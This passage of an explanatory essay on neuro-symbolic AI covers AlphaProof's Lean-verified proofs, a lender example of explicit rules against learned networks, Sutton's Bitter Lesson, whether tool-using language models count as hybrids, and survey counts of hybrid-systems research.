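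AlphaProof, from the same company, covers other branches of mathematics using Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check. A small program at Lean's core accepts a proof only if every step follows. AlphaProof trains in a loop:

1. A language model translates ordinary mathematics problems into Lean.
2. A network searches for a proof by suggesting steps.
3. Lean checks the steps.
4. The network trains on what passed, and then attempts harder problems.

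A faulty translation does little harm in training, because the result is still a problem whose proof Lean can check, but when the system has to solve a specific problem, it would mean proving the wrong statement. People therefore translated the problems by hand for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof solved three of the six, and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal, but some solutions took up to three days.

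A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 35 points, enough for gold and more than the hybrid had scored. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. They did not use a proof checker, so people had to read the proofs to find out whether they were right.

When a model writes hundreds of papers, reading them becomes the bottleneck. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. The company said the results without formal proofs could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. A mathematician who wants to rely on one of the formal results can concentrate on whether the Lean statement expresses the intended theorem, instead of checking every line of the argument.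 The Lean checker makes the result easier to trust, whether or not the model needed it to find the proof.

The lender can't do the same for its main question, whether an applicant would repay, because no program can confirm the answer today. A solver can still confirm that a refusal follows from a recorded default.

### The cost of expressive rules

The simple logic behind the lender's three rules could not properly express "the officer believed that the applicant had concealed a default", which is a statement about somebody's belief about somebody else's action. Lenat and Marcus explain that a logical language rich enough to express anything people can say in English makes the solver run far too slowly. Most systems therefore use a simpler language. A knowledge graph, for instance, mainly stores links such as "Dana – employed by – the city council". A program can search these links quickly,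 but they cannot easily represent nested beliefs, exceptions or hypothetical cases.

Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc avoids this choice. People write its knowledge in an expressive language, and Cyc also stores it in other forms suited to particular kinds of problem. More than a thousand specialised programs each handle one kind quickly, so Cyc rarely needs the slow general method. They say Cyc can reason this way in real time, but this is again the developer's own claim. An expressive language also doesn't remove the computation that exact inference requires when the rules have to work with a network's probabilities.

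Rules can also take a lot of labour to write. Cyc's developers began in 1984 and spent well over a thousand person-years on it, writing much of its knowledge by hand. A lender needs only a tiny fraction of that. A language model can draft the rules, as in Amazon's service, but people still have to review the drafts.

Rules also go out of date. Mättas and colleagues recommend releasing every rule update separately from network updates and testing it against the unchanged network. If the lender changed both on the same day and refusals rose, it would not know which change was responsible. They also suggest testing the system with cases it should reject. For the lender, these could be old files with a known default but an otherwise excellent application.

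### Built-in knowledge against general learning

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. He says this helps for a while and satisfies the researchers personally, but progress eventually stalls, and general methods that use more computing power overtake these programs. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

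Suppose 100 of the lender's applicants have a prior default, and experienced officers would approve 20 of them because the debts were small and repaid long ago. A hard rule that rejects everyone with a prior default gets those 20 wrong. If the network alone would misjudge 30 of the 100, the rule reduces the errors to 20. After years of better data, the network alone might misjudge only 10, and the same rule would then double the errors to 20.

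Marra and colleagues similarly warn that incorrect or overly strict constraints can lower the performance of hybrid systems and push their outputs away from the patterns in the data. The lender could write an exception for old debts, but only after noticing that it needed one. It should therefore keep measuring the network's results with and without each rule, since a rule that once improved accuracy may later reduce it.

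This argument assumes the officers' decisions are correct. If the lender's policy is to refuse anyone with a prior default, the rule makes no errors, and a network that imitates the officers breaks the policy 20 times. Sutton's examples have an outside standard of success, such as winning at chess, but a lender chooses its own policy. A network can't learn from past files, however many there are, that the lender has since changed that policy. The case for explicit rules is therefore strongest where they record a decision that someone has the authority to make, and weaker where they record a guess about how the world works.

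Sutton's argument is also compatible with some symbolic methods. He names learning and search as two general methods that benefit from more computing power, and a classical planner is a search program. He objects to knowledge that people write in for a particular problem. The Tufts hybrid is in between, because a solver inferred its rules from transitions that people had labelled.

Belle and Marcus argue that scaling up networks is not enough, because networks need a great deal of data, do not easily take in expert knowledge, and can give outputs that violate known constraints. More capable models have weakened the point about expert knowledge, since a user can now put it into a written prompt. The point about constraints still holds, because a better model may break a rule less often but can still break it. Belle and Marcus consider hybrid systems probably necessary for progress but insufficient,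 partly because formal methods may miss harms that nobody can quantify.

### Whether a language model with tools is a hybrid

The two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence, since many current language models can call other programs. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, combines a language model with conventional software. Marcus calls it neuro-symbolic in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, citing leaked source code in which one central file has 3,167 lines and 486 if-then tests. He also counts AlphaProof and chatbots that run code as hybrids, and concludes that Claude Code is better because of its symbolic part, not scaling.

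He gives no measurement to support that conclusion. Someone could test it by running the same software with a weaker model, and the same model with much simpler software, to see which change reduces performance more. The number of if-then tests is little evidence by itself, because almost all conventional software contains them.

Belle and Marcus are more cautious in their joint paper, which mentions the debate over whether adding a Python interpreter counts in the same way as adding a SAT solver and leaves the question open. Under Mättas and colleagues' definition, whether a system is a hybrid depends on whether a solver or interpreter runs what the model writes, so a chatbot can be a hybrid for one question and an ordinary language model for the next.

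Training also makes it harder to distinguish hybrid systems from purely learned ones. Marra and colleagues note that developers use solvers and proof checkers to supervise the training of leading models, so a model that answers without any tools may still owe some of its skill to symbolic programs. Marcus could count such a model's success as evidence for hybrids, while a supporter of Sutton could count the same success as evidence for general learning.

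A lender has a narrower concern, whether its conclusions pass through rules it can read and change. A language model that writes and runs a short program for each application may count as a hybrid by Mättas and colleagues' standard. But the lender did not write that program, and the model may write a different one for the next applicant. To get the control described in the loan example, the lender would have to fix the rules in advance and let the model supply only the facts.

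### What the research has covered

Mättas and colleagues coded 313 findings from 152 papers, most of them published between 2020 and mid-2026. They grouped the findings into 65 combinations of goal, design and function. Performance accounts for 23 of these, understandability and reliability for 20 each, and ethics, which includes accountability, for two, based on five papers. The ethics count is low partly because they counted an ethics paper only if its system had an explicit record or rule and a procedure for acting on it.

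They also classify each combination in their tables by its function in the system. Only seven of the 65 concern oversight, which covers monitoring, auditing and correction by people. The evidence on oversight is also weaker. Mättas and colleagues label evidence as measured, formally proved, only claimed, or not evaluated. Of the 140 labels for performance, 127 are "measured", compared with 10 of the 24 for oversight, where another 10 are "claimed".

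Measured performance improved most consistently in designs where rules shape the network's training. But as with any soft constraint, a clerk can't delete such a rule from the weights afterwards, and Mättas and colleagues warn that outdated or badly specified knowledge can end up there too. A lender that chose a design only for its published performance gains could therefore get a more accurate network that is no easier to correct.

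Colelough and Regli found a similar imbalance in *Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024*. They analysed the 167 papers, out of 1,428, that met their criteria, which included having available code. Of these, 63% dealt with learning and inference and 28% with explainability and trustworthiness, with some papers in more than one category. Only 5% dealt with metacognition, the kind of self-monitoring that SOFAI uses to decide when a fast answer is good enough.
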